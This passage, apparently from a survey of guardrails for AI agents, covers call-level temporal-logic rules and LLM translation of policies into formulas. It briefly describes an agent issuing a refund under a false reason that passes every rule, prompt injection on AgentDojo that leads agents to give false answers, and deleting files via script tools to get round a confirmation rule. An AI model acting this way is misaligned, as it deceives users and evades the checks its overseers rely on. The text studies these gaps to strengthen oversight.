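Suppose the agent verifies a customer, gets approval and refunds 30 dollars, giving the reason as "arrived broken" when the customer had only changed their mind. Every rule holds, because the calls are in the right order and the amount is within the limit. A rule can search the text for a pattern, but it can't verify that the text is true. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of harm needs a separate check on content.

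Xiao and colleagues tested a call-level rule on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. They replayed recorded runs from 22 models and blocked sensitive calls whose target came from such a source and had no legitimate role in the task. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent. In 82 per cent of the attacks that still worked, the agent made no malicious call for the rule to block. For example, it might have given the user a false answer. In the rest, the harmful calls contained only legitimate values.

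Tools that can run any script create another gap, because an agent can use them to delete a file without calling the delete tool. The rule "before deleting a file, ask the user" then holds vacuously if it is defined only over calls to the delete tool.

### From ordinary language to a formula

Few people who write policies or give robots instructions know temporal logic, so researchers use language models to translate their words into formulas. *RESTL*, by Fang, Jin and colleagues, gives examples of typical errors by a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. One requirement was that whenever a signal z₁ is below 0.2, z₂ "remains" below 0.3 from 1 to 3 time units later. The model wrote "eventually[1,3]" instead of "always[1,3]", so z₂ would only have to be below 0.3 at one moment in that interval. In another formula, the model left out the condition that the car is in reverse gear.

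A third requirement was that the temperature rise above 30°C at some point between two and four hours. The model added a clause requiring it to stay above 30°C for that whole period. Fang and colleagues classify this as redundancy, but the extra clause changes the meaning.

Their own method trains the model further with rewards for using the right predicates, preserving the meaning, and matching the length and symbols of a reference formula. Accuracy rose from 50 to 68 per cent on one dataset and from 29 to 60 per cent on another. In samples of 100 formulas, errors in operators fell from 39 to 15 and errors in numbers from 27 to 18. The accuracy score compares symbols, so a correct formula scores lower if it is written differently from the reference.

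A stricter test is whether two formulas hold on exactly the same traces. By this standard, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) got only 27.8 per cent of its translations right, although 93.7 per cent were valid formulas. The best general-purpose LLM in the comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 15.4 per cent. That model dates from 2024, so current models may do much better.

In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) translate instructions into formulas without generating text. Their model answers fixed questions, such as whether the robot must visit a place and which one, and a program assembles the formula from the answers. Another version handles nested rules by choosing the formula's symbols level by level. Both versions always produce a valid formula and are small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer.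 On a benchmark of instructions for a mine rover, the method made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best fine-tuned language model and used about a tenth of the time and energy. Schön and colleagues point out that a valid formula can still have the wrong meaning.

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's retail rules from the policy document. An agent using Qwen3-8B had the same compliance and completion rates with these rules as with the hand-written ones. The two sets of rules weren't identical, however, and testing on one policy and one benchmark may not expose the differences.

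Researchers can measure a translation's accuracy against a reference formula, but a user with a new requirement doesn't have one, so a person has to check the result. ContrAgent translates each formula back into ordinary language for review, and people inspected all the contracts in its experiments. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) discusses explanations that link each part of the requirement to part of the formula, and diagrams that show the formula as a timeline.

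An explanation written by an LLM may restate the requirement and hide the error. Example traces are harder to misread. For the rule about z₂, a program could show the reviewer a run in which z₂ is 0.2 one time unit after the trigger and 0.5 from then on. The mistaken formula accepts this run and the correct one rejects it. A reviewer who doesn't know temporal logic can still say whether the rule should accept the run.
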